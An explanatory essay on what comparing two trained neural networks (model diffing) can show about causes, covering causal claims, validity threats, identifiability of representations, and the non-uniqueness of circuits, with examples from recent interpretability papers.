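# What Comparing Two Trained Neural Networks Can Show About the Causes of Their Differences

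## The causal questions that a comparison of two networks can ask

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output through a long series of simple calculations. The numbers that determine those calculations are its *weights*, and a large language model has billions of them. A training procedure starts with random weights and gradually adjusts them to bring the outputs closer to what the developers want. People can learn very little from reading the finished weights, so researchers often study a network by comparing it with another. Researchers who work on language models call this model diffing. Most often they compare one model before and after further training, but they also compare models trained on different data, models from different developers, and models whose training differed only in its random numbers.

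Researchers who compare two trained networks often conclude that a training choice created some internal mechanism, or that the mechanism accounts for a difference in behaviour. Whether such a causal conclusion follows depends partly on the quality of the measurements. It also depends on which causal question the researchers had in mind before measuring anything, and whether the pair of networks they chose was suited to it.

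### The parts of a network and the steps of training

A network computes in stages called *layers*. Each layer takes in the numbers from the layer before it and computes new ones, called its *activations*. Activations change with the input, while weights stay the same. A layer's *representation* of a set of inputs is the pattern of activations it assigns to them. Some directions in the space of activations track recognisable properties of a text, such as its language or tone. Researchers call these directions *features*. A *mechanism* is a group of parts whose interactions produce a behaviour. For example, one part may find the previous occurrence of the current word, and another may copy the word that followed it.

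The standard training procedure for a language model fits in a single line, which Lesci, Meister and colleagues give in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024). The developers shuffle the training texts, cut them into batches, and after each batch change the weights by the rule

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η ∇L(θₜ₋₁, Bₜ)

Here θₜ stands for all the weights after batch number t, Bₜ for the batch, and L for the loss, a measure of how badly the network predicts that batch. The gradient ∇L points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, so the minus sign moves the weights the other way, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. The computer chooses the starting weights θ₀ and the order of the batches at random, generating these choices from a number called the *random seed*.

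The *training recipe* is everything that specifies the training: the architecture (the layout of the layers), the data, the objective, the optimiser settings and the seeds. A *run* is one execution of a recipe, and it produces one network. When researchers refer to several runs of the same recipe, they usually mean runs that differ only in their seeds. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained network, the *base model*, on new data or with a new objective.

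### Three claims about one pair

Suppose that a developer fine-tunes a base model on dialogues in which an assistant admits its mistakes. A researcher takes a hundred conversations in which the assistant has made an error and has each model review the work. The base model admits the error in 10 of them and the fine-tuned model in 60. The researcher also examines both models' activations with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate model trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. One entry (a *latent*) in the fine-tuned model's dictionary is active on confessions of earlier mistakes, and the base model's dictionary has no such entry. The numbers are invented, but the feature is real, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses it to warn against reading too much into a finding of this kind.

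Joining the two findings into one explanation, that the dialogues gave the model a confession feature and the feature makes it confess, requires three separate claims. The *training claim* is that a change in the recipe caused an internal difference, here that the dialogues produced the feature. The *mechanism claim* is that the internal difference causes a difference in behaviour, here that the fine-tuned model admits more errors because of the feature. The *mediation claim* is that the change in the recipe affected behaviour through the internal difference, here that the dialogues raised the rate of admissions by producing the feature.

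The researcher has so far established none of them. Finding the feature in the fine-tuned model does not show that the model uses it, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out. Failing to find it in the base model also does not show that the base model lacks representations that could steer it towards confessing. The feature might be new but only register confessions in the text, without influencing what the model writes next. The training claim would then be true and the mechanism claim false. Or the base model might already have had the feature, too weakly active for the dictionary to detect, and fine-tuning might only have strengthened its connection to the output. The feature would then cause the admissions, but the dialogues would not have created it.

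The mediation claim is harder to establish than either of the others, because it also requires estimating how much of the change depends on the feature. If the researcher switches the feature off in the fine-tuned model and the rate of admissions falls from 60 to 45, then roughly 15 of the 50 points that fine-tuning added depend on the feature. The other 35 have another cause, perhaps that fine-tuning weakened a tendency to blame the user.

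In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) compared base and fine-tuned models of 1 to 9 billion parameters with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on two networks at once. They used ten "model organisms", models that researchers fine-tune on purpose to show a known behaviour, such as belief in a made-up fact. They report that their method reliably isolates directions causally responsible for the fine-tuned behaviours and enables effective mitigation. This is evidence for the mechanism claim and, because the behaviours came from fine-tuning, partial evidence for mediation. It does not show whether the directions were new, since a behaviour can depend on a direction that the base model already had.

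*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) studies "thinking" models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Its method builds up the difference between the base and thinking models from interpretable components, rather than taking it apart, and measures how much of the thinking model's performance this recovers. Low recovery suggests that training added something the components cannot represent. High recovery is good evidence that the components are enough to produce that performance, though the trained model may produce it in a different way.

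In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish between asking why a model did something on a given input and asking why it developed that behaviour. They argue that most research on mechanisms describes what a finished model computes but not how training produced that computation. When comparing two networks, researchers may also mistake evidence for a mechanism claim for evidence for a training claim, or the reverse.

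### What it takes to call something a cause

The simplest rule for finding a cause by comparison is the method of difference, which the philosopher John Stuart Mill formulated in the nineteenth century. It compares a case in which a phenomenon occurs with a case in which it does not. If the two differ in only one circumstance, and that circumstance is present only where the phenomenon occurs, then it is the effect, the cause or "an indispensable part of the cause". The encyclopedia article *Mill's Methods of Induction* illustrates the rule with two similar pieces of iron, heated and hammered in the same way. A smith dips only one in water, and that one becomes harder. The dipping is therefore at least part of the cause, but the heating may have been needed too.

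If two training runs differ only in the confession dialogues, and only the run with the dialogues produces the feature, this shows only that the dialogues were a necessary part of what produced it in that run. They may have worked only because the base model already had some representation of errors and apologies. Quite different data might have produced the same feature.

The method also assumes that the phenomenon has a cause on a limited list of factors that could matter. No two cases agree in every circumstance but one, so the investigator checks only that they agree on all but one of the listed factors. Fine-tuning nearly always changes several factors together, and in such cases, according to *Mill's Methods of Induction*, the investigator can conclude only that the cause is somewhere among them.

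A rule built for a deterministic world sits awkwardly with training, in which chance plays a part. Statisticians mostly work with an account in terms of potential outcomes, which Holland set out in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986) and credited to Donald Rubin. It starts from units, the things that a treatment can act on. For a unit u, Yₜ(u) is the outcome that would follow if u received the treatment, and Y꜀(u) the outcome that would follow if the same u received the control. The causal effect on u is the difference

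Yₜ(u) − Y꜀(u)

No one can observe both outcomes on the same unit, which Holland calls the fundamental problem of causal inference. For example, a child who spends the year on a new arithmetic programme cannot also spend that year on the old one. A researcher can assume that the unit is stable enough for an earlier measurement to stand in for the missing one. Alternatively, the researcher can estimate an average effect instead of the effect on a single unit, by treating some units, leaving others as controls, and subtracting the controls' mean outcome from that of the treated units.

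A network is a much more convenient unit than a child because the base model is a file, and the researcher can fine-tune one copy and leave another unchanged. The unchanged copy will behave tomorrow as it does today, so the stability assumption, which Holland rightly calls untestable in general, is about as safe here as it ever gets. The researcher can find the effect of this fine-tuning run on this base model, compared with no fine-tuning, by subtracting the unchanged copy's rate of admissions from the fine-tuned copy's. The run raised the rate by about 50 points. Tests of the mechanism claim have the same advantage. The unit is the fine-tuned model with a particular input, the treatment is switching the feature off, and the researcher can run the same input with the feature on and with it off.

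As Holland insists, an effect is always relative to some alternative. The base model represents only one alternative, a network with no fine-tuning. A claim about the effect of the confessions in the data needs a different control, a network fine-tuned just as much but on dialogues that contain no confessions.

### This pair, or the recipe

Often the interest lies in what a training choice does in general, and for this König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, adapt the average effect to the training of large general-purpose models. Let ψ be a recipe, a a change to it and y an outcome. The recipe-specific treatment effect is

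τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

where E stands for an average and ∅ for no change. In words, it is the average outcome with the change minus the average outcome without it. The outcome can be any property of interest. With the strength of the confession feature as y, the formula expresses the training claim; with the rate of admissions as y, it gives the total effect on behaviour, which a mediation claim then divides among paths. The mechanism claim falls outside the formula, because its treatment is a change inside a finished network and leaves the recipe alone. The ideal experiment, in König and colleagues' terms, trains many models with the change and many without, and compares the averages. At the scale of the largest models no one can afford it.

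There is a wrinkle in the definition. König and colleagues count the random seeds as part of the recipe. Taken strictly, ψ then pins down one particular run, and only small uncontrollable variations remain to average over. What most people mean by the effect of a training choice is an average over seeds as well:

Eₛ[y(a, s) − y(∅, s)]

with s for the seed. A claim about one pair of runs with a common seed concerns a single term of this average. A claim about the recipe concerns the whole of it.

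The two can differ, as Lesci and colleagues show in a study of memorisation, which they define as the effect of training on a text on the model's ability to predict that same text. Earlier researchers had estimated it by training several models with the text and several without, and averaging over starting weights and data orders. Lesci and colleagues object that the result describes an architecture rather than any particular model. Their own method uses a single run. It measures how much better the model gets at predicting the texts in a batch, starting just before it trains on them, and subtracts the improvement over the same period on texts it never trains on. They applied the method to the Pythia models, a public series with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and found that by the end of the first pass through the data, the models had retained the most recent texts best. Averaging over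 shuffled orders would have removed this effect, since every text comes late in some orders and early in others.

Biderman and colleagues find the same split in data attribution, the search for the training examples behind a given behaviour. Some methods estimate what would happen if the developers reshuffled the data and trained again, while others estimate how each example affected one particular model. Researchers commonly confuse the two. Biderman and colleagues add that anyone who compares models across seeds is choosing to treat whatever is peculiar to one seed as noise. Whether that choice is sensible depends on the purpose. A developer about to release one particular network has good reason to care about its quirks, while a developer choosing data for the next ten networks has much less.

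Confusing a single pair of networks with the average causes the most trouble for mediation claims. Suppose the dialogues strengthen the confession feature in half of all runs, but in those runs the feature has no effect on admissions. In the other half, the feature increases admissions, but the dialogues don't change the feature. On average, the dialogues strengthen the feature and the feature increases admissions, but the dialogues don't affect admissions through the feature in any run.

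### Four kinds of validity

König and colleagues sort the ways in which a causal conclusion can fail under four headings, which they take from the social sciences.

*Statistical validity* concerns whether an estimate from a limited sample is reliable. With a hundred conversations per model, the 50-point difference has a margin of error of about 11 points, which is precise enough for a claim about these two networks. For a claim about the training recipe, the sample is the set of fine-tuning runs, and there has been only one. Ten thousand more conversations would make the estimate for this pair more precise but would not show how the result would change with a new seed.

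A reliable difference may still not be causal, and *internal validity* concerns whether it is. Suppose that the researcher had collected forty published models instead of training any, and found that those with confession dialogues in their training data admit more errors. Developers who include such dialogues may also put more effort into honesty in other ways. That effort would be a *confounder*, a factor that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. A causal conclusion formally requires exchangeability, which means that the outcomes the models would have had under each treatment are independent of the treatment they actually received. An experimenter can secure this by assigning the treatment at random, but a researcher who only observes other people's models has to argue for it from outside knowledge, because the observations alone cannot test it.

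*External validity* is whether an effect found with one training recipe holds for another. An effect measured in a model of one billion parameters applies to a model a hundred times larger only if τ(a, y; ψ) is the same for both recipes. This assumption can fail even without a change of scale, since König and colleagues cite research in which conclusions about the best training data reversed when other settings changed.

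*Construct validity* concerns whether the treatment and outcome, as measured, represent what the researchers were asking about. Researchers often use fine-tuning as a substitute for changing the original training because it takes less compute. König and colleagues give an example from privacy research of how this can mislead. Fine-tuning usually repeats the same private texts several times, while the original training typically includes them once, so fine-tuning experiments overestimate how much a model leaks. Similarly, fine-tuning on confessions may be a poor guide to what confessions in the original training data would do.

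The problem with the outcome is worse. The researcher wanted to know whether the base model has a confession feature, but measured whether a dictionary contains one. Fine-tuning can rotate the direction that carries a feature, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that dictionary methods cannot currently distinguish a rotated feature from a new one. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), an apparent difference between models can also arise partly from how the dictionary was trained. In their formal analysis, König and colleagues take the original outcome as given and ask only whether a substitute preserves the effect. Leaving the original outcome unexamined is reasonable for benchmark scores, but when the outcome is an internal feature, that choice of outcome is often the weakest part of the argument.

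### Four kinds of pair

How vulnerable a comparison is to these failures depends a good deal on what the two networks share. Two unrelated models, such as models from different companies, differ in almost everything, including data, architecture, size, seeds and date. König and colleagues single out date as a confounder because newer models differ from older ones in many respects at once. Comparing two unrelated models controls only for the factors they happen to share. Researchers can still test a mechanism claim by intervening inside each model, but a training claim needs assumptions that the pair provides no evidence for.

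Two runs of the same recipe share their architecture, data, objective and settings, so any difference between the resulting networks must come from the seeds or from small irregularities in the hardware. Comparing them therefore cannot show what the shared ingredients do, but it gives a baseline for how much networks can differ when the recipe stays the same. If the developer repeats the fine-tuning with a new seed and the confession feature does not appear, then the dialogues alone did not determine whether it would, and runs can differ in more than detail.

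The method of difference applies directly when two runs differ in one ingredient. The design removes confounding by everything held fixed, which can include the starting weights if the runs share a seed. If the seeds differ too, the runs differ in two ingredients. Even with a common seed, the runs soon diverge, because each update starts from the weights left by the previous one, so one changed batch alters every later step. The final difference is still an effect of the change under that seed. The same change might have had a different effect under another seed, so a claim about the recipe needs several such pairs with different seeds. A single ingredient can also be hard to isolate. For example, adding dialogues to the training data either lengthens the training or displaces other text.

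A base model and its fine-tuned descendant have the most in common. The descendant starts from the base's weights, so it inherits the architecture, the effects of the data and every accident of the original training. None of these can confound the comparison, and every difference in the weights comes from the fine-tuning. Few other comparisons in this field give so firm a result, but it applies to the fine-tuning as a whole rather than to any particular part of it. The confession dialogues also had a conversational format, a polite tone, and a certain length and vocabulary, and training on them added some thousands of updates at a particular learning rate.

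*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) tested a version of Google's Gemma that had been fine-tuned to tacitly assume its user was a woman. Two automated methods, one using a sparse autoencoder and the other a language model, compared it with its base model. Neither found the assumption, but both found real differences in behaviour that were side effects of the fine-tuning. An internal feature behind one of those side effects would also have been a product of the fine-tuning, but a researcher who linked it to the assumption about gender would have been wrong.

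In the running example, the developer could guard against this mistake by training a second descendant from the same base. The training would use the same settings and the same dialogues in the same order, but with each confession replaced by a neutral remark of equal length. If the feature appeared in both descendants, the confessions were not needed to produce it.

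## What a network's outputs reveal about its internal representations

Researchers can observe a network's outputs much more easily than they can interpret its internals, but they can infer the internals from the outputs only if outputs determine internals, at least roughly. Otherwise, the fact that two models admit their mistakes equally often is not evidence that both have a confession feature. Two networks can also differ internally in ways that don't affect behaviour, and a researcher who finds such a difference may mistake it for a cause of behaviour.

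Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if the available evidence determines it. Someone who knows only a couple's combined income cannot work out what each person earns, so the separate incomes are not identifiable. Often the evidence determines a quantity up to some set of harmless changes. A table of distances between towns, for example, determines the shape of the map but not which way is north. For a network, the best possible evidence about behaviour would be the probability it gives to every possible output for every possible input, and the question is how much of the representation this evidence would determine.

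### The linear identifiability theorem

There is a precise answer for networks that end the way language models do. The last layer of such a network turns an input x into a list of M numbers, the *embedding* f(x). For every possible output y, such as each word in its vocabulary, the network also has a list of M numbers, the *unembedding* g(y). It multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products to get a score f(x)·g(y), and converts the scores into probabilities:

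p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Z(x)

Dividing by Z(x), the sum of the exponentials over all outputs, makes the probabilities add up to one. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) showed that in this family the probabilities determine the representations up to a linear transformation. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof.

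The theorem requires a *diversity condition*, which ensures that the network uses all M dimensions. With one output y₀ as a reference point, there must be M other outputs for which the differences g(y₁) − g(y₀), …, g(y_M) − g(y₀) are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a sum of multiples of the others. The same must hold for the embeddings of some M + 1 inputs. A network can meet the condition only if it has more than M outputs. A model like GPT-2 has enough, because its vocabulary contains about 50,000 words and word pieces and it has far fewer dimensions.

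Now suppose that a second network, with embeddings f′ and unembeddings g′ of the same length M, gives every output the same probability as the first network does, for every input. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

f(x)·g(y) − log Z(x) = f′(x)·g′(y) − log Z′(x)

The same equation holds for the reference output y₀. The Z terms do not depend on the output, so subtracting one equation from the other removes them:

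f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y₀))

The diversity condition supplies M outputs for which to write this equation. Let L be the matrix whose columns are the M differences between unembeddings in the first network, and L′ the corresponding matrix for the second. Then the M equations together are

Lᵀ f(x) = L′ᵀ f′(x)

The columns of L are independent, so Lᵀ has an inverse, and multiplying by it gives

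f(x) = A f′(x), where A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹ L′ᵀ

The matrix A is the same for every input because it contains only unembeddings. It is also invertible. By the diversity condition, the first network has M independent differences between embeddings. A maps the matching differences in the second network to these, which would be impossible if A collapsed any dimension.

An invertible matrix can rotate, stretch and skew a representation, but it cannot merge two distinct points or bend a straight line. So if a weighted sum of activations can read something from one network's embeddings, another weighted sum can read it from the other's. For example, if a linear classifier can detect confessions in one network, one with different weights can detect them just as well in the other. The two networks need only the same set of outputs and the same M. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026), a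 later paper by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, points out that they can differ in architecture and number of layers.

The theorem also implies that if no linear map connects the final representations of two such networks, their outputs must differ somewhere. This is one of the few cases in which an internal difference guarantees a behavioural one. But the theorem does not show where the outputs differ, and they may differ only on words that neither network would ever produce.

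All this concerns the final representation, so the theorem does not cover a confession feature in a middle layer. Nielsen and colleagues describe the identifiability of earlier layers as an open problem. Mathematicians have made some progress with ReLU networks, whose neurons output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) gives geometric conditions under which the exact function of such a network determines all its hidden layers except the last, up to reordering and rescaling the neurons. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) reports that experiments on ReLU networks suggest ambiguities beyond reordering and rescaling become rarer as the layers get wider and more common as the network gets deeper. These results also require knowing the function exactly.

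### Nearly equal outputs

Two separately trained networks almost never give exactly the same probabilities, so the theorem would be far more useful if nearly equal outputs implied nearly equivalent representations. Whether they do depends on what "nearly equal" means. The usual measure is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which for a single input is

KL(p ‖ p′) = Σ_y p(y|x) log [p(y|x) / p′(y|x)]

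Researchers compute the KL divergence between the two networks' output probabilities on each input, then average it over inputs. The divergence is zero if the two networks give identical probabilities and positive otherwise. It is a natural choice because the standard training loss equals the KL divergence between the data and the network, plus a constant.

The formula weights each output by its probability under the first network, so outputs that network considers improbable barely affect the divergence. Suppose the first network gives a word a probability of one in a million and the second gives it one in a billion. The word adds only about 0.000007 to the divergence, yet the natural logarithms of the two probabilities differ by almost 7. The proof of the theorem depends on these logarithms and weights rare and common outputs equally.

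Nielsen and colleagues use this gap to build two networks with almost the same outputs and very different representations. In the first network, all the unembeddings have the same length ρ and point in different directions. Each input's embedding is closest in direction to the unembedding of its most probable label, so inputs with the same label form a cluster. To make the second network, they shuffle the unembeddings among the labels and move each cluster along with its label. Cats might then lie between dogs and horses in one network and between ships and trucks in the other. For suitable shuffles, no linear map turns one arrangement into the other.

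Both networks still assign the highest probability to the same label for every input and differ only on the other labels. As ρ grows, each network puts nearly all its probability on the top label, so the differences have less and less effect on the KL divergence, although the embeddings do not change. In a simulation, raising ρ from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.8866 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation stayed near 0.001 throughout, on a scale where 0 means that two representations have no linear relation and 1 means that they are linear transformations of each other.

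Something similar happened when Nielsen and colleagues repeatedly trained an image classifier in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. The classifier's final representation had two dimensions. Two of the networks had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55. The truck cluster lay between the automobiles and the ships in one network, and between the automobiles and the horses in the other.

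This example is weaker than the constructed one. The KL divergence between the two classifiers was about 1.1, higher than for any of the simulated pairs, so their probabilities were not nearly equal even though they performed equally well. With ten clusters in two dimensions, each cluster also has few neighbours, and a larger representation would have more room. The example still shows that equal test loss is poor evidence of similar representations.

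Nielsen and colleagues therefore propose a stricter measure, the *log-likelihood variance distance*, which gives improbable outputs full weight. For each label y, it compares the two networks' log-probabilities, after dividing each by a scale ψ that reflects how much that network's log-probabilities vary from input to input. The main quantity is the standard deviation of the difference:

√Varₓ[log p(y|x)/ψ(y) − log p′(y|x)/ψ′(y)]

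This is zero if the difference is the same for every input. The distance is the largest such value over the labels, or over matching quantities with the roles of inputs and labels swapped, with small extra terms for differences in scale.

Nielsen and colleagues prove that if this distance is at most ε, then the dissimilarity of the two representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions in each representation. Their dissimilarity score runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 for linearly equivalent networks, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M). That threshold is 0.25 for two dimensions and 0.0005 for a thousand. The two CIFAR-10 classifiers, whose representations had two dimensions, were about 1.55 apart. The theorem therefore guarantees only that their dissimilarity is at most 6.2, and Nielsen and colleagues report that the bound was vacuous for these models.

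Their later paper uses a simpler measure, based on differences between the networks' *logits*, the scores f(x)·g(y) before conversion into probabilities. A small logit distance guarantees similar representations. A small KL divergence guarantees a small logit distance, but only if both networks give every output at least some minimum probability τ. In that case the squared logit distance is at most the divergence multiplied by

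4(log τ)²/τ

With 50,000 possible outputs, τ is at most 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. Nielsen and colleagues themselves conclude that the guarantee is too weak to help in practice.

The same paper shows how this can affect concepts that people care about. Nielsen and colleagues trained "teacher" networks to recognise both the kind of bird in an image and an attribute such as the colour of its crest, then trained "student" networks to reproduce the teachers' probabilities for the kind of bird. Students that minimised the KL divergence named the bird correctly 93% of the time, compared with 91% for the teachers. But a linear classifier could identify the attribute from these students' representations only 6% of the time, compared with 92% for the teachers' representations and 3% for guessing. When the students minimised differences between logits instead, the classifier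 was correct up to 75% of the time.

The students trained on KL divergence ended up further from their teachers in KL divergence than the other students did, so some of the gap may come from poorer imitation. Even so, a researcher comparing one of these students with its teacher would find a concept almost missing from the student. Both name the birds about equally well, so the missing concept could hardly explain a difference in naming them.

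### Many mechanisms for one behaviour

Outputs reveal even less about a network's mechanisms than about its representations, because a mechanism includes how the parts of the network interact as well as what they represent. In addition to examining outputs, researchers looking for mechanisms intervene inside the network and check that the effects match their explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether only one explanation can pass such tests.

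Méloux and colleagues used networks small enough to check every possibility. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, and it computes the logical function XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. One common strategy is to find a *circuit*, a subset of the neurons and connections that can do the task without the rest, and then work out what its parts do. The researchers found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then listed every way to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that matched the neurons' activations. Each circuit had 535.8 readings on average, for a total of more than 45,000.

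The opposite strategy starts with a proposed algorithm and looks for neurons that carry out its steps. To test a match, the researcher replaces the activations of a group of neurons with their activations on a different input and checks whether the output changes as it would under the algorithm. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms for XOR and found 159 matches that passed this test perfectly, including some for each algorithm, although the two algorithms break the task into different steps.

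Some of these thousands of explanations are presumably near-duplicates. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first strategy. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, which gives some reason to hope that networks that perform many tasks are less ambiguous. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

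Later research found the same problem in language models. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "Anna and Tom met, and Tom gave a book to", where the right answer is the name that appears only once. They searched for a small set of connections that could do the task with all the others switched off, then another that overlapped with it as little as possible. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet either set alone produced the right name every time. They then found 20 such sets with little overlap.

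This does not mean that GPT-2 contains two complete, independent mechanisms. When Chen and colleagues switched off the first set and left everything else on, the model chose the right name only 46% of the time, even though more than 90% of the second set was still on. Either the few shared connections matter a lot, or the remaining connections interfere when the first set is missing. Running a set of connections in isolation shows what it can do, but it may behave differently in the intact model.

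Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, changed only a few neurons and left the rest of the model running. One of the test questions asks who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. To answer Scar, the model must first work out that the main character is Simba. Yavuz chose 12 neurons and gave them the activations they have when the question asks only who the main character is. For most questions of this type, the change made the model prefer the intermediate answer, which is Simba in this example.

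Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. Two subsets with no neurons in common were each enough to change the answer for 3 of 10 questions in a Qwen model, 7 of 10 in a Llama model and 7 of 8 in a Gemma model, all with between 1 and 2 billion parameters. This was much more common when the model had only a slight preference for the right answer (13 of 15 cases) than when its preference was strong (4 of 13). Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the data, but the pattern makes sense, because many different changes can reverse a close decision. Some of the apparent ambiguity may therefore come from how close the model was to changing its answer.

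Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that mechanistic explanations are not ambiguous in principle, because a network has a unique underlying explanation, given by its actual internal computations. On their view, an explanation is faithful only as far as its intermediate steps match the network's activations at every layer, and matching the outputs is not enough. This standard would exclude many circuits that work only in isolation. But it does less to settle what the activations mean, since the competing interpretations of the XOR circuits were all consistent with the same activations.

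Méloux and colleagues also consider the more pragmatic reply that several explanations can coexist if each helps people predict or control the network. That may be acceptable for a single network, but it causes problems when researchers compare two. Suppose a search finds one circuit for a task in the base model and a different one in the fine-tuned model. Both circuits may exist in both models, and the search may have found a different one each time. Before concluding that fine-tuning replaced one mechanism with another, a researcher should test each circuit in the other model. Repeating the search on the same model would also show how much its results vary between runs.

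### Representations that vary while the function stays the same

So far the evidence consists of a theorem about final layers and examples of ambiguity elsewhere. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, give a complete account of a hidden layer for one very simple kind of network. It has two layers of weights and no nonlinear steps, so its output is

ŷ = W₂W₁x

The hidden representation is h = W₁x. Braun and colleagues describe all pairs of W₁ and W₂ that achieve the lowest possible training error, regardless of the method used to find them.

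There are infinitely many such pairs. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden representation but leaves every output the same. The hidden layer can also carry information irrelevant to the task, as long as W₂ cancels it. The linear identifiability theorem rules out this second possibility for the final representation. Under the diversity condition, the unembeddings span all M dimensions, so any change to the final representation changes some output. This is not guaranteed for hidden layers in general.

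Networks with similar outputs can have very different hidden representations. Braun and colleagues took a task about items in a hierarchy and found weights that solved it perfectly while the items' hidden representations formed the shape of an elephant. Two networks can also have the same W₁, and therefore the same hidden representation of every input, but produce different outputs because their W₂ matrices differ.

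But some of the best solutions are much less arbitrary than others. If the weights or activations are as small as they can be without increasing the error, the training data determine how similar the hidden representations of any two inputs are. The representation can then vary only by being rotated or reflected as a whole. Braun and colleagues asked what might lead a network to such a solution. A network does not need one to perform well on new data or to be robust to noise in its inputs.

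Robustness to noise in the weights does. If small random errors disturb both sets of weights, then with suitably scaled noise the expected loss over P training inputs X is

(‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² + c) / 2P

where c is a constant. An error in W₁ reaches the output multiplied by W₂, and an error in W₂ reaches it multiplied by the hidden activations W₁X. A robust network therefore has to keep both small, which leaves no room for irrelevant information. Among networks this robust, the same training data do lead to the same representation, apart from rotations and reflections.

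Braun and colleagues could not derive an equally complete result for nonlinear networks, but their simulations agree with the linear one. They trained a ReLU network on handwritten digits and reshaped its hidden activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants, without changing its answer for any training image. They also rescaled or duplicated neurons, or added idle ones, while keeping every output exactly the same. The altered networks lost accuracy faster than the original when noise disturbed their weights. Braun and colleagues suggest that this difference in robustness may tend to make representations similar, but they warn against assuming so without specific justification.

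### Whether training favours similar solutions

Solutions with strange internal representations exist, but ordinary training does not necessarily find them, and there are reasons to think that it often favours solutions with similar representations. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) proves an extreme version of this for a type of linear network. The paper models a side effect of training on small random batches as an extra penalty on large gradients. In almost all the solutions with the lowest error, two networks' representations do not match, but the penalty selects the solutions in which they do. The two networks, which can differ in width and depth, therefore learn the same representation in every layer, apart from rotation and scale.

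When a solution has small gradients, small changes to the weights have little effect on the loss. The proof thus relies on much the same property that restores the link between function and representation in Braun and colleagues' analysis. It also relies on the strong assumptions that the networks are linear and that the errors remaining after training do not depend on the input. Ziyin and Chuang point out that the result fails without the second assumption, which real data can easily violate.

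Experiments with nonlinear networks give more modest support. Nielsen and colleagues trained classifiers to sort points on a plane into 4, 6, 10 or 18 classes. They varied the layer width from 16 to 256 neurons, trained 20 networks with different seeds at each width, and kept those with accuracy above 90%. Wider networks had more similar representations on average, and the similarity varied less from pair to pair. Roeder and colleagues had earlier found that representations came closer to linear equivalence as networks and datasets grew.

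Nielsen and colleagues' wider networks also had more similar outputs, as measured by the log-likelihood variance distance. The experiment therefore cannot show whether width favours similar representations directly or brings the outputs so close together that the representations must be similar too. In the second case, the experiment would support the link between outputs and representations only under a strict measure of closeness, and ordinary comparisons of accuracy would still reveal little about the representations. The task was also very simple, with two-dimensional inputs and representations.

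The review *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) cites many studies that found similar representations in networks with different starting weights, widths and architectures, but notes that the apparent agreement depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity. The research so far gives reason to expect some similarity between networks trained in similar ways, but not to assume that two particular networks share a feature because they behave alike.

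A fine-tuned model can remain very similar internally to its base model even if their behaviour differs a great deal, because it starts from the base model's weights. Two models trained separately don't have this shared starting point, and equal rates of admitting mistakes would be very weak evidence that both have the confession feature. A hundred conversations reveal far less about a model than its full set of output probabilities would, and even the full set would determine only the final representation, up to a linear map.

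## How the choice of coordinates creates and hides differences

A layer represents each input as a list of numbers, each giving a position along one axis. The set of axes is the *basis*. A linear change of basis can change every number in the list without losing any information. A researcher who compares the activations of neuron 512 in two networks assumes that axis 512 means the same thing in both. This assumption is almost always wrong for networks trained separately, but it is usually close to right for a base model and its fine-tuned descendant.

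### Changes of coordinates that leave the outputs alone

Nearly all language models are *transformers*, which alternate between attention blocks, which move information between words, and feed-forward blocks, which process each word separately. A feed-forward block computes

FF(x) = W₂ φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

Each row of W₁ belongs to one hidden neuron, the nonlinear function φ acts on each neuron separately, and W₂ adds up the results. Swapping two neurons' rows in W₁ and b₁, along with their columns in W₂, leaves the sum unchanged, so the order of the neurons is arbitrary. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* explains that attention heads, the parallel units of an attention block, can be swapped in the same way.

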